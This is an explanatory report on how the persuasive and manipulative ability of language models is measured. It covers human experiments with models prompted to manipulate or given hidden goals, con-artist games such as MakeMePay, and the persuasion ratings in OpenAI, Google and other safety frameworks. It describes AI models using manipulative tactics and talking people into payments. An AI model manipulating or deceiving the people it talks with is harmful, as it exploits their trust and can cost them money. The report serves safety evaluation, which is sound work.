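The researchers invented the funds, the supplements and the non-profits, so nobody could lose savings or take an actual supplement. An internal review board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. At the end, every participant watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz to check their understanding.

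The table gives the share of people who did what the model or the cards promoted. The rows on switching include only people who had started on the other side.

| Outcome | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
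| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after a conversation with the odds after reading the cards. The odds are the share of people who had the outcome divided by the share who didn't. The largest ratio, 4.76, was for people who already preferred the promoted fund. Among them, 49% of those who talked with the manipulative version of the model moved at least half of their remaining money into the fund, compared with 17% of those who read the cards.

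The model had clear effects on beliefs about finance and policy, staking the bonus and signing petitions. Its effects on donations and paying for supplements could easily be due to chance. In health, the version with only a hidden goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

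The weak results in health may be a poor measure of the model's ability. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than in the other domains, perhaps because it is built to be cautious about medical topics. The health cards that the control group read also looked like reviews from other users, and they changed more minds than the cards on policy or finance did. A model can therefore seem like a poor manipulator because it is compared with persuasive material.

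It isn't clear how much of the influence was manipulation in the strict sense. A language model that checked the policy transcripts found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for them and in 8.8% when they hadn't, yet people changed their minds on policy about equally often in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change and maligning other groups with more, but these are only correlations. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome *persuasive* efficacy because participants may also have responded to ordinary arguments.

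### How many people a test needs

Experiments with people also have to be large. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model is more persuasive than an old one by at least 1 percentage point on a 100-point scale. The number of people who must talk to each model is

> *n* = 2 × *σ*² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of people's opinions and *d* is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 comes from a significance test at the 5% level, and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. With a standard deviation of 25 points,

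> *n* = 2 × 625 × 7.84 / 1 = 9,800.

The developer would need 19,600 people in all. Conversations in the British experiments on 707 issues typically lasted nine minutes, and at that length these people would spend nearly 3,000 hours in total talking to the two models.

A difference of 1 point is worth detecting because in those British experiments a tenfold increase in training compute went with a gain of only about 1.6 points. Larger differences take far fewer people to detect, about 390 per group for a difference of 5 points. Akbulut and colleagues had roughly 1,100 people per group in each domain, enough to detect a difference of about 3 points on such a scale. Researchers can also reduce the number of people they need by asking for opinions beforehand. If opinions before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first rating cuts the number needed for a 1-point difference to about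 3,500 per group.

Showing that a model almost never succeeds is a different problem. Dassanayake and colleagues suggested 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time. If its true success rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts would be 0.999ⁿ. The developer needs this to be at most 1%:

> *n* = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,600.

That means 4,600 attempts at each task without a single success, or about 6,600 if one attempt succeeds. Hacking attempts can run automatically, but each attempt at manipulation needs a new person, because someone who has already talked to the model isn't an independent test. A model that passed could still succeed up to a thousand times in a million conversations.

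The standard also works only for outcomes that almost never happen by themselves, such as giving a stranger a password. In DeepMind's policy experiments, 31% of people who started on the other side switched after reading the cards. To detect a 0.1-percentage-point increase in that rate from a model, with the same 5% test and 80% power as before, a developer would need more than three million people per group. Opinion experiments can therefore detect a sizeable effect, but they can't realistically show that a model's effect is as close to zero as this standard requires.

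### Simulated people

Simulating the people being persuaded avoids both the small samples and the risk of harm in human studies. A developer can run thousands of conversations overnight and can tell the model to behave worse than any review board would allow with people. But it is hard to know how the results relate to real people.

*A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) argues that earlier simulations left out the reasons behind people's views. In its example, two people find camping exhausting, but one remembers a leaking tent and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent answers only the first person's objection. The paper's benchmark has 1,000 personas with histories of this kind, and an attempt counts as a success only if the persona explicitly accepts the proposal with no conditions left.

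They compared the new benchmark with three older ones, using DeepSeek to write all the persuasive messages. When DeepSeek also played the persuadee and judged the result, it succeeded 20% to 37% of the time on the new benchmark, depending on the persuasion method, and 78% to 100% of the time on the older ones. The next table shows results for the most successful of the three methods, with different models as persuadee and judge.

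| Persuadee and judge | Success on three older benchmarks | Success on *A Thousand Faces* |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 89–100% | 37% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82–89% | 49% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81–88% | 10% |

The same persuader, using the same method, succeeds anywhere from 10% to 100% of the time, depending on the persuadee. A developer could therefore support a claim that a model can't persuade people by choosing persuadees who are hard to persuade. The stricter benchmark isn't necessarily more accurate. Readers found its personas' reasons easier to identify than those in one of the older benchmarks, which suggests that they are better characters, but nobody has shown that real people would agree to the same proposals at the same rate.

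Simulations are more useful for comparisons. On the new benchmark, the three persuasion methods ranked in the same order whichever model played the persuadee, even though the success rates differed widely. Simulations also suit tests of whether a model will try to persuade, such as the one Kowal and colleagues built.

But a simulated listener also changes how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini talk to both real and simulated participants. When told to manipulate, it used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to simulated people, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people. Without that instruction, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The researchers think the gap probably arose because real and simulated participants behaved differently in conversation.

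### Model judges and small sums of money

A model judge can count manipulative tactics in transcripts, so nobody has to measure whether people changed their minds. DeepMind's judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts. It agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time on a set of borderline cases, but these were deliberately the hardest cases, so the judge would normally do better. People themselves don't agree well on where manipulation begins, and experts agreed slightly more with the judge than with the ordinary raters.

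Even a perfect judge would count only attempts to manipulate, and in the policy experiments many more attempts had little extra effect on people. A developer can use these counts to show that a model often tries to manipulate, but a low count doesn't show that its attempts would fail or that it can't change minds by other means. For this reason, the survey by Noels and colleagues leaves out studies that score only the text, without any response from a person.

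A test that involves money is more convincing than an opinion scale because it shows whether the model can change what people do. In DeepMind's finance experiments, talking with the model made people more likely to stake a $1 bonus they could have kept. Between 60% and 62% staked it, compared with 52% of those who read the cards.

It is hard to predict how people would respond if their life savings were at stake. They would probably be more careful with large sums, and might sleep on the decision or ask a relative, but someone with a lot to lose may also be easier to frighten. Because the non-profits in the policy experiments were fictitious, the researchers stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. Outside an experiment, people can check whether an organisation exists, although many victims of fraud never do. An unrealistic test can therefore overstate a model's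 power to persuade as well as understate it.

### What a failure to manipulate is worth

In DeepMind's health experiments, Gemini did no better than a set of cards when it wasn't told to manipulate, and it did worse on one measure. Those results alone would have made the model look harmless, but in the finance experiments it nearly doubled the share of people who switched funds. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results in one domain don't predict results in another, so evaluators should test each high-stakes setting where people are likely to use a model.

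How much a null result should reassure a developer depends on how often a dangerous manipulator would produce the same result. Suppose that, before testing, the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. A harmless model would show no clear effect in a safe experiment 90% of the time. A dangerous one might also show none 60% of the time, because the participants were alert, the stakes were trivial, the vulnerable people were missing or the model refused to try. After a null result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

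> 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%.

The experiment has barely changed the developer's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous. If a dangerous model would show no effect only 10% of the time, the same null result would lower that chance to 10%. These numbers are invented, but a developer who cites a null result needs some reason to think the experiment could have detected a dangerous model.

Researchers could check whether an experiment can detect manipulation by having skilled human manipulators attempt the same task as the model. If the humans succeed and the model doesn't, the experiment can detect manipulation, and the model's failure is some evidence that it is less able to manipulate people. If the humans fail too, the setting probably makes manipulation too hard for anyone. Even if they succeed, their success would validate the experiment only for the stakes a review board allows.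 King writes that Google DeepMind is still exploring ethical ways to test more serious situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, in which people may be easier to influence.

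## How the same models have scored on persuasion, cyber and biology

When a company tests one model for persuasion, hacking and weapons biology, the results show directly how its abilities compare. In an October 2023 post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected AI to reach “superhuman persuasion” well before superhuman general intelligence. OpenAI's own ratings soon seemed to fit a broader version of his prediction, in which persuasion is ahead of technical skill, though he didn't mention hacking or biology.

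### OpenAI's ratings

Under its first safety framework, OpenAI rated each major model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories. The table lists the ratings from OpenAI's system cards, roughly in order of release.

| Model | Persuasion | Cyber | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Medium (borderline) | Low | Low (biology only) | Low |
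| o1-preview and o1-mini | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| o1 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

GPT-4o had the most uneven results. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that it solved 19% of hacking challenges at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level, with ten attempts at each. In 100 trials of autonomy tasks, such as setting up another language model on a rented server, it completed some steps but never a whole task. OpenAI rated it medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories. Its overall rating was medium because OpenAI used the highest of the four.

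OpenAI tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness by having people read its articles or talk with it about topics such as abortion and the minimum wage, then comparing the effects with those of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o wasn't more persuasive overall, but it beat the human articles in three of twelve comparisons, which was just enough for a medium rating under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance. That result is modest, because a model as persuasive as the writers would have come out ahead in about six of the twelve by chance, unless OpenAI counted only clear wins.

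The same model was less persuasive in speech than in writing. In an experiment with more than 3,800 people, conversations with its voice version had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person, and its audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones. OpenAI rated the voice version low for persuasion. A model's persuasion rating can therefore differ between writing and speech while its hacking ability stays the same.

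All the models in the table got a medium rating for persuasion, although their technical ratings differ. These ratings can't show whether the two kinds of skill are related, because the persuasion rating is the same for every model. A medium rating also covers a wide range of ability, so test scores are more informative.

### Why medium doesn't mean the same in every category

The persuasion ratings depended on how models compared with people. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) explains that o1 was rated medium because its arguments were about as persuasive as human writing on the same topics, and not high because it didn't outperform the best human writers.

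For biology, a medium rating meant a model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered the risk limited because these experts already know most of what they need. A high rating required a model to give meaningful help to novices.

To be rated medium for cyber, a model had to advance the exploitation of real weaknesses in software. OpenAI gave o1 a low rating when it solved 13% of professional-level challenges, and gave deep research a medium rating when it solved 47% without access to the web. The challenges changed slightly between the two models, but the threshold for medium was probably between those scores.

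A model could therefore get a medium rating for persuasion by doing what many people can do. Most adults can write a passable argument about the minimum wage, and even randomly chosen laypeople moved opinion in the British experiments, but very few people can solve a professional hacking challenge. Human-level performance is easier to reach in persuasion than in hacking, so it isn't surprising that models reached it sooner.

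The persuasion test was also closer to actual harm than the cyber tests. OpenAI measured GPT-4o's effect on the opinions of real people, whereas a hacking challenge is a puzzle with a known solution. OpenAI's *deep research system card* pointed out that real attackers have to chain several weaknesses together and avoid detection, without knowing in advance whether a weakness exists. OpenAI didn't think that releasing a model with a medium cyber rating posed a significant risk to the public.

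OpenAI nevertheless attached the same consequences to each level in every category. It could release a model rated medium or below after safeguards, and continue developing one rated high or below. The levels were supposed to represent comparable risk rather than comparable skill. Whether they did depends on how much damage a medium-rated persuader can do, which none of these tests measured. GPT-4o reached medium for persuasion but not for hacking. This supports the claim that persuasion becomes dangerous earlier only if OpenAI set both thresholds at about the same level of danger.

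### Two models with opposite strengths

OpenAI published results for deep research and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Deep research writes long reports from web sources and is based on an early version of the reasoning model o3. GPT-4.5 was the company's largest language model at the time, but OpenAI hadn't built it for long reasoning about science and mathematics. Internal testers found it warm and intuitive. In the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the model did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities.

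The persuasion results were different. OpenAI had both models play its con-artist game MakeMePay, with $100 at stake, and its codeword game MakeMeSay. GPT-4o played the victim in both.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| College-level hacking challenges | 16% | 55% |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 2% | 47% |
| Fixing real software problems | 38% | 68% |
| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols | 18% | 28% |
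| Tacit knowledge for biological threats | 72% | 72% |
| MakeMeSay: games won | 72% | 24% |
| MakeMePay: conversations with a payment | 57% | 36% |

The hacking and game scores for deep research come from tests without web browsing. GPT-4.5's win rate in the codeword game MakeMeSay was three times that of deep research, but its success rate on professional hacking challenges was less than a twentieth as high. Deep research also did worse at MakeMeSay than the older GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that deep research didn't refuse to play either game, so refusals don't explain its lower MakeMeSay score. A developer who inferred GPT-4.5's skill at these games from its hacking score would have wrongly ranked it below deep research.

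But GPT-4.5 had broad knowledge and matched deep research on the tacit-knowledge questions about biology, so it wasn't a weak model in general. Its hacking scores were a poor guide to its general ability, so they were unlikely to be a good guide to skills that depend on that ability. The comparison is stronger evidence against inferring persuasion from hacking than against inferring it from general ability.

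Which of the two models did better at the con also depends on the measure. GPT-4.5 often asked for only $2 or $3, so it got paid frequently but raised less in total. Deep research collected 21% of all the money available, the most of any model OpenAI tested. It averaged about $58 per successful conversation, while GPT-4.5 must have averaged less than $37. A fraudster who can talk to any number of people might prefer small payments from many victims, while one with only a few rich targets would want larger payments from each.

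OpenAI had earlier commented that success at MakeMeSay appeared to correlate with a model's intelligence, after o1 and its smaller relatives beat GPT-4o at the game by about 20 percentage points. About two months later, deep research was an obvious exception. The rank correlation between MakeMeSay and professional-level hacking scores is −0.4 across GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and deep research, and 0.5 without deep research. Four models are too few to settle the matter, and in the larger comparison of fifteen models, MakeMeSay scores did tend to rise with general capability.

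The models' scores differed much less on tests of persuasive writing. OpenAI asked people to grade replies by models and human commenters to posts from the Reddit forum r/changemyview. GPT-4o, o1 and deep research all did better than a randomly chosen human reply about 80% to 90% of the time. In another test, people chose the more persuasive of two short political messages. A version of o1 from before safety training won 47.1% of its comparisons with the latest GPT-4o, although it was much better than GPT-4o at hacking.

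These graders judged how persuasive a text seemed, not whether it changed their own minds. The games have a larger weakness, because the victim was always GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 succeeded in the games, but when Hackenburg and colleagues tested models in political conversations with British adults, it was slightly less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

### Eighteen models on a different scale

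The pattern in OpenAI's ratings also appeared in other developers' models. In the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed 18 models from seven developers. It divided each kind of risk into green, yellow and red zones. A yellow rating was an early warning that called for stronger safeguards, and a red one meant development or release should stop.

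No model entered a red zone. Most entered the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, but none did for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

The models differed widely in technical ability. Llama 3.1 8B solved 7% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition and scored 20% on a coding benchmark, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 87% and 92% on the same tests. Most of the models still got the same warning for persuasion, so a model can't need much technical skill to get it.

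Reaching the yellow zone for persuasion may not have required much persuasive skill either. The laboratory counted persuasion as successful if it significantly shifted the opinion of a person or another model. Akbulut and colleagues found that even static information cards changed many people's minds, so a statistically clear shift isn't necessarily a dangerous one. For hacking, the yellow zone was for models closer to carrying out an attack on their own. As with OpenAI's medium rating, the colours show which line the models crossed first but not how the lines compare.

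The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported that newer reasoning models were significantly better at persuasion and manipulation than earlier generations. Persuasion had started ahead on this scale and was still improving.

### Gemini's gains in hacking and manipulation

*Gemini 2.5*, a 2025 technical report from Google, assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro for hacking, weapons, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment, meaning hidden pursuit of goals the model's developers don't share. The report had no category for manipulation. The model didn't reach a capability threshold in any of the four areas, but its cyber ability had risen enough for Google to test it more often and speed up work on safeguards.

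Google added manipulation to its assessments in time for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares the model with its predecessor on both manipulation and cyber. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest tasks in a set of hacking challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. That put it above Google's alert threshold, which is meant to give warning that a model may reach the capability threshold before the next assessment. But it completed none of 13 newer challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish, so it was still well short of running an attack by itself.

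To test manipulation, Google recruited 610 people in Britain, separately from its later, much larger study. Some talked with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro, which were told to persuade them and could use manipulative tactics, and the rest read cards. Both models changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but wasn't significantly more effective, and neither model came near the alert threshold.

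On Google's scale, hacking was closer to its threshold than manipulation was, the reverse of GPT-4o's position on OpenAI's scale. The manipulation study was too small to show that manipulation had stood still while hacking surged. Only 421 of the participants talked with a model. If Google divided them evenly between the two models, and opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. With 421 people for each model, that minimum would be about 5 points. Both figures are well above the gain from a tenfold increase in training compute in the British experiments.

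The evidence for the gain in hacking isn't overwhelming either. If the 12 challenges were a random sample of hard hacking tasks, solving five more of them would fall just short of the usual 5% level of statistical significance. Other evidence of progress in hacking makes the gain believable. But Google judged hacking by a count of solved tasks and the other domain by a test of statistical significance, which matters when comparing the two verdicts.

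A newer model can do better on biology tests and still get a lower risk rating. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, had reached Google's alert threshold for weapons, and Google at first couldn't rule out that it had also reached the capability threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory biology questions and about equally well on a test of virology troubleshooting. But it didn't reach the alert threshold, because Google had revised its framework to follow real-world harm more closely.

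Google also calls its threshold for manipulation exploratory. To reach it, a model must systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to add to severe harm. That is far more demanding than matching ordinary human writing, which was enough for OpenAI's medium rating. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore be more persuasive than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o was rated medium and Gemini did not reach Google's threshold.

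### Whether hacking has overtaken persuasion

OpenAI stopped rating its models on persuasion in 2025, after saying it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion in the real world. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* was the first under its second framework, which tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Neither model reached the High level in any of the three. The card did not rate persuasion, so its ratings can't show whether persuasion was still ahead.

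OpenAI's models have since advanced much further in hacking. GPT-4o solved 1% of professional-level hacking challenges. Two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The framework summary on the page for OpenAI's *deep research* describes a model at High, the level below, as one that removes bottlenecks to attacks by automating whole cyber operations or the exploitation of vulnerabilities.

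Nobody can rate Astra's persuasion on the old scale, but experiments with people suggest roughly where recent models might fall. OpenAI rated o1 below high because it didn't outperform top human writers. By spring 2026, the models tested by Hackenburg and colleagues had out-persuaded elite debaters. That result might have earned them a high rating, although their lead depended on writing long replies quickly.

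If that estimate is right, persuasion rose from medium to perhaps high while hacking rose from low to critical. Hacking improved so quickly that the strongest models now probably rank higher on it than on persuasion, at least relative to OpenAI's thresholds, which reverses the earlier order. This doesn't refute Altman's prediction, which compared persuasion with general intelligence. The contest with the debaters fits the first half of that prediction, at least for text conversations.

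However, inability arguments are mostly about weaker models, so a reversal among the strongest ones does little to help the developer of a small open model. A small model may still fail nearly every professional hacking challenge, as GPT-4o did in 2024, but GPT-4o's other results are a good reason to test the small model's ability to persuade separately before calling it harmless.

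## Why safety frameworks include or leave out persuasion

Large developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers they test for, the capability thresholds for each, and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI tracked persuasion from 2023 and removed it in April 2025, while Google added a threshold for manipulation five months later.

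A company might leave persuasion out of its safety framework because its models are bad at it, because it can't measure the ability well, or because it thinks the harm should be dealt with some other way. Only the first reason would support an argument that a model is safe because it can't persuade well. In the other two cases, a model can pass every test in the framework and still be dangerously persuasive.

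### OpenAI's levels of persuasion

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI tracked risks in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It intended these to be the smallest set of tripwires that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. The persuasion category included deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access).

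OpenAI rated each category separately, explaining that capabilities in different domains don't necessarily improve at the same rate. It tightened its precautions when any rating rose, so a low cyber rating couldn't justify skipping the persuasion tests. OpenAI also planned to test versions of a model fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, since ordinary testing might miss capabilities that fine-tuning could bring out.

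The persuasion levels depended on how much human work a model could replace cheaply. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes effort, such as talking personally with each voter or making a highly polished podcast. A model could produce any amount of material, up to its own level of persuasiveness, at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model's persuasion matches | OpenAI's reason for the level |
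|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are everywhere and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human writing, or a conversation with an ordinary person | It would help biased journalists, election campaigns and typical scammers, like a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

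The upper levels are hard to test. OpenAI didn't define a "country-wide change agent", and someone who changes a country usually has fame, an organisation or access to the media as well as good arguments. OpenAI mostly compared its models' arguments with replies by ordinary Reddit users, which is a much lower standard. A direct test of the critical level would require researchers to talk people into seriously harming themselves, which no review board would allow. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

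### The five criteria of April 2025

Instead of refining the persuasion levels, OpenAI removed them. Under the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
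- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI credited Meta's safety framework as a partial source of these criteria. It kept cybersecurity, narrowed CBRN to biology and chemistry, and replaced model autonomy with AI self-improvement. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It didn't say which criterion they fail, but it argued that many persuasion risks need solutions at a systemic or societal level.

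OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures that would apply instead: the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. OpenAI also points to its work on technical standards and state laws for recording where digital content comes from. Such records may help people recognise machine-made content, but they do little for someone who knowingly takes advice from a chatbot.

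### Which criterion persuasion fails

Poor measurement can't be the whole explanation for leaving out persuasion. If it were, OpenAI should have put persuasion on the list of research categories it created in the same revision. That list is for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria, in some cases because nobody can measure them rigorously. It includes autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological weapons.

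Severity is a more serious obstacle. A model could swing an election without killing anyone or causing economic damage on the required scale, so political harm doesn't count unless it leads to such harm. Fraud could count, but losses of $200 billion would take 200 million victims losing $1,000 each. In 2023, however, OpenAI also defined catastrophic risk by economic damage, deaths and severe injuries and still tracked persuasion, so the definition of severe harm doesn't explain the change by itself.

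Propaganda and fraud are much older than language models, but the "net new" criterion also depends on cost and scale. In 2023 OpenAI was worried about cheap mass persuasion in particular, so persuasion arguably meets the criterion.

The remaining requirement, that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet. Opinions usually change gradually, and other people can answer a false claim before it spreads further. In the experiments with expert persuaders, only about 15% of the models' effect remained after roughly ten months. But an election can be over before opinions drift back, and a victim of fraud may never recover the money.

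None of these reasons depends on models being poor persuaders. When OpenAI dropped the category, it had been rating its major models medium for persuasion, the highest level at which it could release them. In the document that made this change, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. It may have meant this to include persuasion, which it had tracked until then, but its examples were biology and cybersecurity, and it didn't give low ability as a reason for removing persuasion.

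OpenAI's framework still covers some social skills under other categories. One research category, long-range autonomy, covers a model's ability to carry out a cyber attack without human direction, including any social engineering the attack needs. Another, undermining safeguards, includes deception. OpenAI still studies social skill as a means to a technical attack or an escape from control, but not when persuasion itself causes the harm.

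### The case for and against removing it

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that an anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable for the company to deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than helping someone carry out a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn cite research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories.

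The point about ambiguity is good, but it also applies to the risks OpenAI kept in its framework. Knowledge of biology helps people develop medicines, and finding flaws in software helps its owners fix them. OpenAI expects some of the greatest benefits of AI to come from the capabilities it tracks.

Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research organisations, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. The severity criterion misses such harm, however terrible for individuals, unless it adds up to thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

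Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might stop prioritising risks just as their models approached them. The timing partly supports her concern, because a high rating, one step above medium, would have stopped a release under the old rules. But nothing OpenAI published shows that it expected a high rating. The revision also allowed it to release models rated high if it had adequate safeguards, so it could have kept persuasion in the framework and still released such a model.

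In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that many problems with persuasion need a response from society. But he argues that if a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, society couldn't cope even with advance warning. People couldn't be relied on to repair the damage, because those the model had persuaded might not want to. The model might even convince them that it wasn't dangerous. He therefore thinks OpenAI should measure persuasion well before it becomes a serious threat.

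No experiment with people has shown anything close to that ability. This supports OpenAI's view of the models it had in 2025, but it doesn't address Mowshowitz's concern about whether anyone would notice a much stronger persuader coming. When OpenAI ended its ratings, it also stopped publishing a series of results that might have given some warning.

Another weakness of OpenAI's alternative measures is that a company can monitor conversations and close accounts only while a model runs on computers it controls. Later in 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss for anyone to download, after worst-case tests that covered biology, chemistry and hacking but not persuasion. People who run the model themselves can ignore the terms of service without OpenAI knowing. Testing before release therefore matters much more for an open model than for ChatGPT.

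Bogen also criticised the framework's focus on "frontier" models, the most capable ones. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it didn't consider the model to be at the frontier. Yet GPT-4.1 clearly changed people's opinions in later American experiments by Chen and colleagues. A company that uses general or technical ability to decide which models get a full assessment can exclude a highly persuasive model without testing its persuasiveness.

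### Google's threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation, building on its earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still includes this threshold, along with those for cyber attack and CBRN weapons.

A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified. The change must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model and must reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Fooling one unusually trusting person or shifting opinions about something trivial wouldn't be enough.

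Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI, so it can't conclude that a model is below the threshold just because rival chatbots are equally manipulative. Once a model has reached the threshold, however, Google may consider similar public models when deciding whether a release would add much risk.

The definition has no numbers, and Google doesn't say how large a change counts as substantial. It calls the threshold exploratory, says research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage, and warns that the threshold may change substantially. The cyber and CBRN thresholds aren't numerical either, but Google doesn't call them exploratory.

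Google recommends the same protection against theft, security level 2+, for models that reach any of the three thresholds, though its reasons differ between domains. This level starts from a standard from the research organisation RAND and adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups.

| Domain | Reason to protect the model | Reason not to require costlier security |
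|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a leak could be very damaging | The groups that would gain most are unlikely to be capable of the most sophisticated thefts |
| Cyber | States with large resources might want the model | Automated defences and changes in society could limit the damage |
| Manipulation | The threshold itself implies severe harm | Harm develops more slowly, and social defences can work |

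Google would also follow the same process before releasing a model that reached any of these thresholds. It would develop safeguards (such as safety training, monitoring and user verification), test how well they worked, and prepare a safety case for internal review. Google would therefore give manipulation the same kind of scrutiny as hacking, even though it is less sure how to define manipulation.

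Google set an extra, lower CBRN threshold for models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm. It has no equivalent for cyber or manipulation, so a model could help with many ordinary frauds without reaching any manipulation threshold.

Google and OpenAI both think society can do a lot to counter harmful persuasion, and Google's remark about slow harm resembles OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Google treats these points as reasons for moderate security, while OpenAI treated similar ones as reasons to leave persuasion out of its framework. The companies seem to agree on several facts but disagree about how to manage the risk, so neither decision is evidence that models persuade badly.

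### European rules and OpenAI's second framework

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, gives them less choice about whether to include persuasion. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what the Code might require in practice. METR wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, so it doesn't commit any real company. METR based it mainly on the Code, but warned that it might not match the Code fully and said it wouldn't recommend the policy if regulations didn't require one.

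The hypothetical developer always assesses four systemic risks: cyber attack, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets can be large populations or a few people who make high-stakes decisions, so a model could create this risk by misleading one minister.

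For each of the four risks, the developer defines tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its current models haven't reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable and adds safeguards if it isn't. It completes the full assessment before putting a model on the market and normally repeats it every six months for its most capable models. It also gives independent evaluators access to versions with few safeguards, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed. Under such a policy, a model that failed every hacking test would still have to be assessed for manipulation.

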